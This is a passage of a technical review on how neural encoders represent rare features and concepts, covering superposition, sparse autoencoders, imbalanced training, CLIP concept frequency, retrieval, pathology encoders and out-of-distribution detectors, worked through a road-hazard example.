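In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied a similar model in which features differ in frequency. In one set of experiments, they compressed 1,000 features into 10 to 100 dimensions and varied the weight decay. Strong weight decay led to what they call weak superposition, in which the most frequent features get vectors of length close to 1 and the rest get vectors close to zero. Weak or negative weight decay led to strong superposition, in which the model stores all the features with some overlap. This fits the theory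 of supervised training, where stronger penalties on length also make rare classes vanish.

Rare features were still at a disadvantage under strong superposition. Frequent features tended to have vectors slightly longer than 1 with little overlap, while rarer ones had slightly shorter vectors that overlapped more. With *m* dimensions, roughly *m*²/2 features had vectors longer than 1, up to the total number of features.

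Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. Its vector was its row in the matrix that turns the model's final embedding into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, as expected under strong superposition, and they concluded that all four families are in that regime.

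That is encouraging for rare words but only indirect evidence about rare concepts. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, *m*²/2 is about 8.4 million, far more than a typical vocabulary, but the number of distinct concepts in text could be much larger. The output matrix also has a row for every token by design, whereas an image encoder has no part reserved for "mattress in a traffic lane". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why language models have strong superposition.

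### Searching for rare concepts without labels

If features share dimensions, researchers need a way to separate them. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal vectors of a larger model. It has a large dictionary of directions and approximates each vector as a sum of a few of them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, write its loss as

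*L*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

where *x* is the vector, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly the *i*-th dictionary direction is active. The second term keeps most directions inactive.

Lampinen and colleagues warned in 2024 that squared error favors high-variance features, so a sparse autoencoder may miss other features that the model uses. In the 512-number example, an autoencoder that did not represent mattresses at all would leave only about one four-millionth of the variance unexplained.

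In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found such gaps in a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary, their largest, had 34 million entries, about 12 million of them in use. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them, so the gap was in the dictionary and not in the model.

They also compared how often chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appear in text with whether the dictionary had an entry for each. A concept had an even chance of an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of entries in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use for an even chance of an entry.

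Templeton and colleagues could not tell how much of the frequency effect came from the autoencoder and how much from the model, because the two were trained on similar text. They also note that a concept without its own entry can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

Muhamed and colleagues tried to find rare concepts without building an enormous dictionary. They started with an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2B model that had a dictionary of 16,384 entries. They used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web collection, then trained the autoencoder further on the retrieved text. The resulting dictionary had entries for a much larger share of rare physics words than one trained further on the whole collection. Since the language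 model did not change, the information needed for the new entries must already have been in its internal vectors. The researchers counted a word as covered if it was among the ten words that an entry most promoted in the model's output, which only indirectly measures whether the entry represents the concept.

They also tested a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

*L̃* = (1/*t*) log[(1/*N*) Σ exp(*tL*ᵢ)]

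If nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.4. The new loss is 3.85 when *t* = 2, and it approaches the worst loss, 5, as *t* grows. Muhamed and colleagues report that using the new loss improved the detection of rare concepts but reduced precision.

Another test used specialized autoencoders to remove gender information from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 12.5%. But gender is common in biographies, so this result is more informative about the value of specialized autoencoders than about rarity.

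A missing entry for mattresses in a general dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lost them. Retraining the dictionary on driving scenes with debris would be a better test, but it requires someone to identify debris as a relevant category beforehand.

### Rare words with short vectors

A language model first looks up a vector for each token. These token embeddings are inputs to the model, unlike the output embeddings discussed so far, but they make the effect of frequency easy to see because each token has its own vector.

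Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) studied this effect in *Feature Collapse*, using artificial sentences of 15 words. The vocabulary had 400 words for vegetables, 400 for dairy products and 400 for meats. A sentence's class depended only on the order of these three categories, so "potato" and "achojcha", a rare Andean vegetable, were interchangeable. Within each category, the *i*-th most common word appeared with frequency proportional to 1/*i*, so the most common word appeared 400 times as often as the rarest.

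Their simplest network gave each word a vector of 100 numbers and applied one linear layer to the vectors of the whole sentence. After training, all the vegetables pointed in the same direction, but the rarer ones had shorter vectors. Under symmetry assumptions, Laurent and colleagues derived an equation for the length *r* of a word's vector:

(λ/*L*)(*r*/*c*)[*n* − 1 + exp(*ncr*/(*n* − 1))] = μ

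Here μ is the word's frequency within its category, *n* is the number of categories, *L* is the sentence length, λ is the weight decay and *c* is the length of the final layer's weight vectors. When *r* is small, the expression in square brackets is close to *n*, so *r* is nearly proportional to μ. Making a rare word ten times rarer therefore makes its vector about ten times shorter. The length never reaches zero, so the word is still represented, though weakly.

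This network classified every test sentence correctly when trained on 500 sentences per class, but only 45% of them when trained on five per class. The small sample left some sentence positions with mostly common words and others with mostly rare ones. Because the word vectors differed so much in length, the final layer's weights for those positions became uneven.

Adding layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, gave all word vectors the same length and restored accuracy to 100%. Rescaling was enough because the rare words' vectors already pointed in the right direction. It would not help much with a mattress in an image embedding, because the same vector also represents the road, the weather and other cars, and rescaling the whole vector leaves the mattress just as small a part of it.

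Rescaling also amplifies noise. According to *TIDE* (2026), the embeddings of rare tokens in language models are noisy as well as short, and two such tokens can produce nearly identical vectors if they appear in similar contexts, as with "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" or the numbers 1847 and 1851. In the three categories of words the paper examines, the vectors stayed close together in all but the model's last few layers, and for numbers they were still close in the final layer. When the vectors for two drugs are this close, a smaller error is enough to make a later layer confuse them.

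A model has no examples from which to learn a useful direction for a token that never appears in training. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examines 99 tokens that are deliberately unused in Google's Gemma 3 models and describes their embeddings as collapsed. To test whether this causes problems when engineers later use such tokens, the researchers trained a Gemma 3 model on logic problems with unused tokens as symbols and compared these tokens with ordinary adjectives and letters.

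## How trained encoders perform on rare classes and concepts

Researchers test whether larger encoders keep rare features by training them on data with very unequal class sizes and measuring performance on the rare classes. The most informative experiments try several readouts on the same embedding, because a low score may come from a poor readout rather than a missing feature.

### Training on uneven data

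Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, trained encoders on two versions of ImageNet, each with about 116,000 images. The 1,000 classes were all the same size in one version and ranged from five to 1,280 images in the other. The researchers then froze each encoder and fitted a new linear readout on ImageNet's full training set of 1.28 million labelled images.

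Uneven class sizes lowered a self-supervised encoder's accuracy from 50.4% to 49.5% and a supervised encoder's from 54.3% to 52.9%. In smaller versions of the same experiment, the self-supervised encoders lost at most 1.4 percentage points and the supervised ones at most 3.2.

Even the supervised losses are small, which suggests that the final stage causes much of an ordinary classifier's trouble with rare classes. In another comparison that supports this, from the same paper, a supervised network trained on the uneven data reached 49.3% accuracy, and retraining only its final stage, with all classes sampled equally, raised that to 52.0%.

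These figures are averages, so a loss of 1.4 points across 1,000 classes could be a loss of 14 points on 100 of them and no change on the rest. The common classes also had far more images in the uneven version than in the equal one, so gains on those classes may hide larger losses on others. Finally, the new readout trained on roughly 1,280 labelled images of each class, which few engineers would have for a rare hazard such as a mattress on a road. It had that many even for classes with only five images in the encoder's training data.

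Liu and colleagues tested encoders on rare classes in an artificial version of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each of five common classes and 10 in each of five rare ones. In the common classes, the left half of each image showed the labelled object and the right half came from a random CIFAR-10 image. In the rare classes, the left half was blank and the right half showed the object. A linear readout, trained on 25,000 labelled images of the rare classes, reached 70.1% accuracy with a self-supervised encoder and 44.3% with a supervised one. An encoder trained on only the 50 rare images reached 36.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

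Supervised training did little to make the encoder represent the right halves of images, because those halves didn't help predict the common labels. The self-supervised encoder learned from both halves. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so about half of the random right halves should have shown objects from the "rare" classes. These objects were therefore common in the images even though their labels were rare. This makes the experiment better evidence about a mattress that appears often in images labeled "road" than about a mattress that hardly ever appears.

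Further results from Mildenberger and colleagues suggest that labels cause the damage. On their insect photographs with a 5% rare class, they varied how much the loss used the common class's labels. The readout was right 84.1% of the time without those labels and 80.5% with 90% of them, but only 62.6% with all of them. The rare images were the same throughout, so their rarity alone cannot explain the drop.

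### Where self-supervised training does worse

Later results limit the claim that self-supervised training copes well with rare classes. In *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, Espis, Marzi and Diciotti (2025) trained networks on four medical imaging tasks, including diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Training sets for three of the tasks averaged only 771 to 1,214 images. Supervised training did better in most experiments with small training sets, even when only some of the images had labels. The self-supervised networks were pretrained on the same small dataset later used to fine-tune them, whereas a carmaker could use millions of unlabelled images. Fine-tuning also usually changes the encoder, so these results don't show what the original embeddings contained.

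In a larger-scale experiment, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024, *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*) trained DINO, a self-supervised method, on a very uneven collection of web images. It did notably worse on 11 of 12 test datasets than DINO trained on ImageNet. Web images also differ from ImageNet in other ways, but making training less dependent on the most common kinds of image recovered much of the lost performance.

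In *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) made some classes of medical images rare by removing most of their images. They then compared ordinary contrastive training, which spreads out the embeddings within each batch, with a version that spreads them out across the whole dataset. The dataset-wide version raised a linear probe's recall on the rare classes by an average of 10.28 points. Both encoders trained on the same images, so ordinary training had either left some available information out of the embedding or stored it in a form the probe could not use.

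Part of that gain is unrelated to rarity. The same change raised a linear probe's average accuracy across classes by 6.58 points in the main tests on two-dimensional medical images. The two figures come from different sets of experiments, but they suggest that better training also helped common classes.

### Rare classes and hard classes

A class can score poorly because it is rare or because it is hard to recognize, and results on two large image collections show how much this distinction matters. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (Jeong, Sohn and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy by class size for the uneven ImageNet collection and for iNaturalist, which has 437,500 photographs of 8,142 species. The figures below are for one supervised contrastive method combined with a classifier that corrects for class frequency.

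| Training images in the class | ImageNet, uneven version | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| 20 to 100 | 53.7% | 72.0% |
| Fewer than 20 | 36.2% | 71.1% |

In iNaturalist, encoders did as well on species with fewer than 20 photographs as on species with more than 100. One possible reason is that species resemble each other, so an encoder that has learned to tell common beetles apart already has most of the features it needs for a rare one. ImageNet's classes, which range from dogs to cash machines, have fewer features in common. By this reasoning, a mattress should be easier for an encoder to represent if its training data included many sofas and cushions.

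*Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) notes that other researchers have also found rare classes with higher accuracy than common ones. Some now measure a class's difficulty separately from its size.

Uneven data can also harm the readout without changing the encoder. *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025) reports results for a readout that is a small network applied to embeddings from DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder. On a 100-class dataset, accuracy was 79.2% when the largest class had 50 times as many training images as the smallest, and 70.7% when it had 200 times as many. DINOv2 was already trained, so the drop came from the images used to train the readout.

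### Concept frequency in image–text models

CLIP and similar models can classify images without a trained readout, which is called zero-shot classification. To test whether an image shows a mattress, an engineer embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a mattress" and checks whether the image's embedding is closer to that phrase's embedding than to those for other classes. This can fail because the image embedding lacks the concept or because the text embedding points in the wrong direction.

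*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of CLIP models. The main count included an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. Across ten CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's frequency. If going from 100 images to 1,000 adds five points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about five more. The pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

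They then collected about 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Small samples don't explain the gap, since each concept had about 450 test images. Difficulty may explain part of it, because even people find it hard to tell a tropical kingbird from other kingbirds. The gap was smaller for more accurate models. For each additional point on ImageNet, models scored about 1.6 points higher on the rare concepts.

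Wen and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found that accuracy correlated less strongly with class frequency for CLIP than for supervised networks. CLIP also showed little tendency to predict common classes too often.

They trace part of this to CLIP's training task, which is only to tell apart the captions in the current batch. Many common classes are therefore absent when a rare one appears. In one of their datasets, a batch of 1,024 captions covered only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. When they trained a supervised network to choose among a random subset of classes at each step, it too became less biased toward common classes.

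The two papers are compatible because Udandarao and colleagues average accuracy across many concepts with similar frequencies before plotting the trend. This removes the differences between individual concepts, so frequency can predict the averages well and still predict accuracy on a single class poorly.

Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on 12 to 15 million images could hardly distinguish the classes they failed on from most others, while models trained on at least 400 million confused such classes only with a few close neighbors. No amount of data will resolve some of these confusions, such as the one between ImageNet's separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

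A large training set does not make up for having almost no examples of a class. When Wen and colleagues cut some classes to a single image in a dataset of about 450,000 images, a CLIP model trained from scratch failed on those classes. It did much better when they gave it a text encoder already trained on a larger dataset.

The number of examples of a concept may matter more than its share of the training data. A concept with 1,000 images in a collection of 400 million is 40 times rarer than the mattress, which appears in one image in 10,000. But the encoder trains on 100 times as many examples of that concept as it would of mattresses in a set of 100,000 images, which would contain only 10.

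### Changing the readout

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, tested different classifiers on the same image embeddings. They found that some class names are much rarer in captions than their synonyms ("ATM" is ten times as common as "cash machine"), so their first method replaces each class name with its most common synonym. Their second retrieves up to 500 training images per class, fits a linear classifier to the embeddings of those images and of the class names, and adds its weights to those of the zero-shot classifier.

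They tested both on OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million and 2 billion images. The table gives average accuracy over nine datasets. The "rare" classes are the least frequent 20% in each dataset.

| Readout | 400 million: common | 400 million: rare | 2 billion: common | 2 billion: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard phrases | 65.7% | 52.5% | 68.6% | 58.4% |
| Most common synonym | 67.8% | 56.9% | 69.8% | 61.8% |
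| Linear classifier added | 72.5% | 56.0% | 76.2% | 63.6% |

With the smaller model, changing the names raised accuracy on rare classes by 4.4 points. The image embeddings stayed the same, so the errors this fixed came from the readout. This fits another finding by Wen and colleagues, that class frequency was strongly related to the spacing of CLIP's text embeddings but only weakly to most measures of its image embeddings.

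Training a classifier did not close the gap between common and rare classes. For the smaller model, the gap grew from 13.2 to 16.5 points because common classes gained more. On ImageNet alone, the gap shrank slightly, from 9.6 to 8.9 points. The remaining gap could exist because the embedding represents rare classes less well, because rare classes are harder, or because the classifier had worse examples of them. Parashar and colleagues selected training images by their captions, which are often inaccurate, and had no hand-checked labels for the rare classes. A probe trained on clean, equally large samples of each class would be a better test of the embedding.

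### Common objects in rare combinations

Web images contain plenty of mattresses, but mostly in bedrooms and shops. For an encoder trained on such images, a mattress in a traffic lane is unusual only in its combination of object and setting.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests such combinations using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two concepts appear together than they would by chance:

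PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

One study tested whether CLIP could name an ImageNet object in generated images that combined it with other concepts. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the pointwise mutual information of the concepts in the training captions, and the gap in accuracy was 18%. CLIP can therefore miss an object it normally recognizes because the surroundings are unusual. The test used only zero-shot classification, so the object may still have been recoverable from the embedding.

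*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) examines real photographs of objects that never appeared together in the training data. How often the individual objects appeared was enough to predict how well CLIP handled the new combinations. This suggests that CLIP would handle a mattress on a road, which are both common, better than a combination of two rare objects.

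### Rare names in text search

Text search allows a similar comparison, because a program can find a rare name without embeddings. A dense retriever embeds a question and returns the passages with the closest embeddings. A sparse retriever looks for passages that share words with the question and gives more weight to rare words.

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared dense and sparse retrievers on simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" The dense retrievers did far worse. They could handle common names but not rare ones, unless their training had included questions of the same form. More training questions did not fix the general problem.

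Word matching could find the answer in the text, so the dense retrievers failed at an easy task. But no one fitted a probe to test whether the passage embeddings still identified the person. Training on the right form of question also changes the encoder, so the resulting improvement does not show whether the name could already be recovered from the embeddings.

These retrievers are five years old, and newer ones may do better. But Shavarani and Sarkar (2024), in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, found that retrieving documents by the names in a question led to more accurate answers than retrieving them by comparing embeddings, and took less computation.

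A search can also get worse at finding rare items when the encoder stays the same. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) models a small, fixed group of documents as the number of other documents grows, and predicts a sharp transition. For example, suppose one in a million other documents lies closer to a question than the right document does. A collection of 100,000 usually contains no such document. A collection of 10 million contains ten on average, and the right document misses the top ten more than half of the time, even though its embedding still holds the same information.

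### Rare tumors

Rare cancers are a natural test for pathology encoders, which turn images of tissue into embeddings. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors*, Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues (2026) used four of these encoders on 137 tumors of 12 types. For each case, they searched the others for similar tissue, without training anything for the task.

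They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive results that are correct. The average F1 for the five most common types ranged from 69.0% to 76.6%, and the largest encoder did best. For these types, the embeddings therefore keep the differences between tumors, and those differences are large enough to affect plain similarity. But the average leaves out the other seven types because each had fewer than ten cases. With nine cases, missing one tumor lowers the share found by 11 percentage points.

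Small samples also make it hard to compare encoders. *A Clinical-grade Universal Foundation Model for Intraoperative Pathology* (2025) tests several, including UNI and Virchow (released in 2024), on tissue from different groups of patients. In one group, Virchow's accuracy was 97.8% and UNI's was 97.4%. With the threshold set to detect 90% of positive cases, however, Virchow correctly identified 67.4% of negative cases and UNI only 23.7%.

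All the percentages for that group are consistent with a test set of 215 negative and 14 positive cases. In a test set of that size, detecting at least 90% of the positives means finding at least 13 of the 14, so a single difficult case can determine the threshold. Labeling every case negative would give 93.9% accuracy.

Comparing readouts is useful in pathology too. *Boosting Pathology Foundation Models via Few-shot Prompt-tuning for Rare Cancer Subtyping* (2025) introduces PathPT, which adjusts the text prompts of an image–text model using a few labelled examples. One of the paper's tests is marking where tumors are, which is not specific to rare cancers. On one dataset in this test, the CONCH encoder scored 0.129 without training, 0.350 with a linear probe trained on ten examples, and 0.505 with PathPT.

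On another dataset, with five examples, the linear probe on CONCH's embeddings scored only 0.004. CONCH scored 0.302 without any further training and 0.439 with PathPT. Someone who tried only the probe might have wrongly concluded that the embeddings contained nothing about the tumors.

None of these experiments used driving images. Good results on rare tumors may not carry over to small objects on roads, because a salivary tumor fills much of the tissue image a pathologist selects, while a distant mattress may fill a few dozen pixels of a road scene.

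### Rank and rare-class recall

No study appears to test whether effective rank predicts recall on rare concepts across a set of encoders. Almpanakis and Kreshuk come closest, but they report RankMe and effective rank separately from recall on rare classes.

Studies of overall performance give little reason to expect a strong link. *Manekko* (2026) compares encoders for 3D medical scans and finds that effective rank does not order them by performance. The encoder with by far the highest rank did worse than three others when frozen. Two encoders had almost the same rank, 0.49 and 0.48 on a normalized scale, yet one had the lowest score of the self-supervised encoders used for comparison.

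In text search, *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) finds a strong correlation between effective rank and the share of relevant documents among the top 20 results. But models with higher effective rank also tended to have longer embeddings, which may explain the correlation.

Jeong and colleagues measured a different property, the variance within each class, on the same encoders they tested for accuracy. With the method in the table above, the variance on ImageNet was 0.167 for classes with more than 100 images and 0.362 for those with fewer than 20. The rare classes were thus more spread out than the common ones, even though neural collapse would shrink every class to a point. Another version of the loss made the variance almost equal across class sizes, at about 0.6, but overall accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.4%.

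## Which directions out-of-distribution detectors use

Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to catch hazards that nobody anticipated, so they cannot rely on labelled examples of each hazard, as a readout for mattresses does. Instead, a detector applies a fixed formula to the embedding and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Each detector's formula gives some directions more weight than others, which determines whether a faint concept can set off the alarm.

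The 512-number example shows how much the formulas differ. Embeddings of ordinary images have variance 1 along each of 100 directions and 0.0001 along each of the other 412. A mattress shifts the embedding by 0.5 along one of those 412 directions. The calculations below assume that the ordinary embeddings are Gaussian with mean zero.

### Softmax confidence and energy

The simplest detectors use only the scores that the classifier computes for its classes, *f*_c(*z*) = *w*_c · *z* + *b*_c. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, gives the usual formulas. Softmax confidence turns the scores into probabilities and subtracts the highest one from 1:

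*s*(*z*) = 1 − max_c [exp *f*_c(*z*) / Σ_j exp *f*_j(*z*)]

Energy combines all the scores without turning them into probabilities:

*E*(*z*) = −log Σ_c exp *f*_c(*z*)

Higher values of either one indicate a less familiar input.

A shift of δ along a direction *u* changes the score for class *c* by δ(*w*_c · *u*). If no weight vector has a component along *u*, neither detector's output changes, even for a shift of 500. The weight vectors of ten classes span at most ten directions, so at least 502 of the 512 have no effect on energy. At least 503 have no effect on softmax confidence, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the mattress's direction instead raises the score for "road" in a road image, both formulas wrongly rate the image as more ordinary than they would without the mattress.

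### Distance to the nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor detector stores the training embeddings and measures the distance from a new embedding to the *k*-th closest of them. It needs no classifier, and every direction contributes to the distance in proportion to how much the embeddings vary along it. The squared distance between two random ordinary images averages 200.08, of which the 100 strong directions contribute 200 and the 412 faint ones together contribute 0.08.

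A mattress adds 0.25 to an image's squared distance from an ordinary image. Between pairs of ordinary images, that squared distance has a standard deviation of 28. The nearest of many training images would be closer than a random one, but the mattress would still add only 0.25. The mattress also barely changes cosine distance, which Ray uses. It lengthens a typical embedding from 10 to about 10.01, which changes the embedding's cosine with an ordinary image by about 0.1% of its value.

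### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, measures each direction in units of its own spread. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write its square as

*M*² = Σ *y*ᵢ² / λᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the embedding's distance from the average along the *i*-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix and λᵢ is the variance in that direction. Detectors for classifiers usually compute the distance to each class average, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and keep the smallest.

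For ordinary images, each of the 512 directions contributes 1 on average, so *M*² averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If the engineer computed the covariance from images without mattresses, a mattress adds 0.25/0.0001, or 2,500, to *M*². If one in 10,000 of the images used for the covariance contained a mattress, the variance along the mattress direction rises to 0.000125, and a new mattress adds 2,000, which is still enough to set off the alarm.

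Rarity can make a concept easier to detect. A concept present in a share *p* of the data used to estimate the covariance can add at most (1 − *p*)/*p* to the squared Mahalanobis distance, however far it shifts the embedding, because its own examples increase the variance that the formula divides by. The limit is 9,999 for a concept in one image in 10,000 but only 9 for a concept in one image in ten, which is too little to notice.

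The same division makes the detector sensitive to harmless changes. If a new camera shifted every image by 0.5 along another faint direction, every image's score would also rise by 2,500. Even if the camera only doubled the variance along each faint direction, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the average score would rise by 412, or about 13 standard deviations.

Dividing by tiny variances is also risky because engineers must estimate them. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, note that the estimate becomes unstable unless there are many more images than dimensions. They use a standard remedy called shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance Σ with a round cloud of the same total variance:

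Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(tr Σ/*D*)*I*

Here *D* is the number of dimensions, *I* is the identity matrix and ρ sets the strength. A simpler remedy is to add a constant to every variance.

If that constant is 0.01, each faint direction appears to have 101 times its true variance. A mattress then adds about 25 to a score that averages 103 with a standard deviation of 14, so a detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images would miss about half of the mattresses. In this example, the formula with ρ = 0.01 adds only about 0.002 to each variance. A mattress then adds 122 to an average score of 121 and remains easy to detect, but at ρ = 0.05 it again adds only about 25. A setting that engineers choose for numerical stability can therefore determine whether the detector responds to a faint concept.

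### The residual outside the main subspace

Residual methods measure the part of an embedding that lies outside the directions ordinary images use most. The engineer keeps the top *k* principal components as the main subspace, and the residual *r*(*z*) is the length of what remains after projecting the embedding onto them. ViM, a widely used method from 2022, treats the residual as the score of one extra class:

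*s*(*z*) = exp(α*r*(*z*)) / [exp(α*r*(*z*)) + Σ_c exp *f*_c(*z*)]

The constant α scales the residual so that, on training images, the extra score has the same average as the highest class score.

If the main subspace consists of the 100 strong directions, the squared residual of an ordinary image averages 0.041, with a standard deviation of 0.003. A mattress adds 0.25 to the squared residual. If the highest class score is typically 10, the mattress raises the extra score from about 10 to about 27, which then dominates the formula.

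| Quantity | Ordinary average | Standard deviation | Added by a mattress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between two images | 200 | 28 | 0.25 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, mattresses absent from covariance data | 512 | 32 | 2,500 |
| The same, mattresses in one image in 10,000 | 512 | 32 | 2,000 |
| The same, mattresses absent, 0.01 added to every variance | 103 | 14 | 25 |
| Squared residual outside 100 directions | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

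The result depends on how many directions the engineer includes in the main subspace. If the training data contain mattresses, their direction has the 101st largest variance. A main subspace of 128 directions would include it, so the shift would not change the residual.

The length of the residual also gives more weight to its higher-variance directions, just as plain distance does in the full space. This can matter in real encoders, though not in the example, where all the faint directions have the same variance. *MaRS* (2026) found that less than a third of the directions in the residual space held over 90% of its variance. Relative to ordinary variation, unfamiliar images deviated 1.64 times as much along the fainter directions as along the stronger ones. The method therefore computes a Mahalanobis distance within the residual space, which worked better than plain length.

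### Tests of the faint directions

The example assumes that the hazard lies in a faint direction. Rippel and colleagues tested whether real anomalies lie in such directions, using MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, some with defects such as scratches and dents. They fitted a Gaussian to an ImageNet-trained encoder's embeddings of flawless items and used the Mahalanobis distance to find defective ones. The average AUC was 96.7% at the best of the encoder's nine levels. Plain distance from the mean embedding reached 82.9%. Dividing each of the 272 coordinates by its own standard deviation raised that only to 85.1%, probably because the faint directions are combinations of many coordinates.

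They then repeated the test with only some of the principal components:

| Components kept | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 96.7% |
| Strongest, with 99% of the variance | 93.4% |
| Strongest, with 95% of the variance | 87.1% |
| Faintest, with 1% of the variance | 96.1% |
| Faintest, with 0.1% of the variance | 94.5% |
| Faintest, with 0.01% of the variance | 89.6% |

In the last row, the detector used fewer than 16 directions on average, yet it did better than with the directions that hold 95% of the variance. Rippel and colleagues argue that an encoder trained only on flawless items could hardly learn the features those few directions capture, because these features barely vary in flawless items. Their encoder had learned them from ImageNet's much wider range of images. The section "When training on narrow data hides unfamiliar inputs" covers detectors whose encoders lack such broad training.

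Including low-variance directions increased false alarms. For a smaller encoder, Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that would have flagged 0.3% of flawless items if the Gaussian had fitted perfectly. The detector flagged 13.5% of them when it used all components, 18.9% when it used only the lowest-variance components and 5.8% when it used only the highest-variance ones. MVTec AD averages 242 training images per category, so poor estimates of the small variances probably caused some of these false alarms.

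Kamoi and Kobayashi found a similar pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The nine strongest of the embedding's 512 components gave 94.1% classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the other 503 gave 20.5%. The 503 weaker components were better for detecting the unfamiliar images, with an AUC of 94.05% compared with 88.09% for the nine strongest. The full Mahalanobis distance scored 93.92%, whether or not it used the class labels. Directions that contribute little to classifying the known classes can therefore still help to detect unfamiliar images.

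Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, dispute the idea that low variance itself makes a direction useful. They also used MVTec AD, but added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved detection. Fewer than ten components were sometimes enough for a perfect score, and in most cases the chosen components showed no pattern in their variance.

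Gula and Bertoldo deliberately tested a best case by choosing the components using the same defects they tested on. Components chosen for one type of defect often did poorly on others, so an engineer who doesn't know what the next hazard will look like cannot pick the right few components in advance. The two studies also agree more than they seem to, because Gula and Bertoldo rescaled every component to equal variance before choosing. Plain distance does not include this rescaling, so low-variance components count for less.

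Large pretrained encoders vary more in which directions are useful for detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the strongest or only the faintest directions of several such encoders, with ImageNet as the familiar data. One vision transformer got its best results mainly from the faint directions. Some encoders needed only a few strong directions, while others needed most of the directions. A large average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images along many directions did not guarantee good detection.

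The same study compared detectors by FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The average over 12 encoders and five collections of unfamiliar images was 52.7% for softmax confidence, 40.1% for nearest neighbors and 38.2% for ViM. Detectors that use the embedding did better than softmax confidence. Nearest neighbors came close to ViM despite giving faint directions almost no weight, so many of the unfamiliar images must have differed from ImageNet in strong directions.

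In some networks, low-variance directions make out-of-distribution detection worse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, removed these directions from the embeddings of convolutional networks before computing the Mahalanobis distance. This improved the results in 50 of 64 comparisons. They suggest that the discarded directions mostly held irrelevant variation.

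Detectors that use the Mahalanobis distance can also make errors because of an embedding's length. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that, in many models, unfamiliar inputs with short embeddings get small distances, so the detector accepts them. Scaling all embeddings to the same length before fitting the Gaussian fixes much of the problem. This may matter for rare classes, because the theory of supervised training predicts that strong penalties shrink the embeddings of these classes toward zero.

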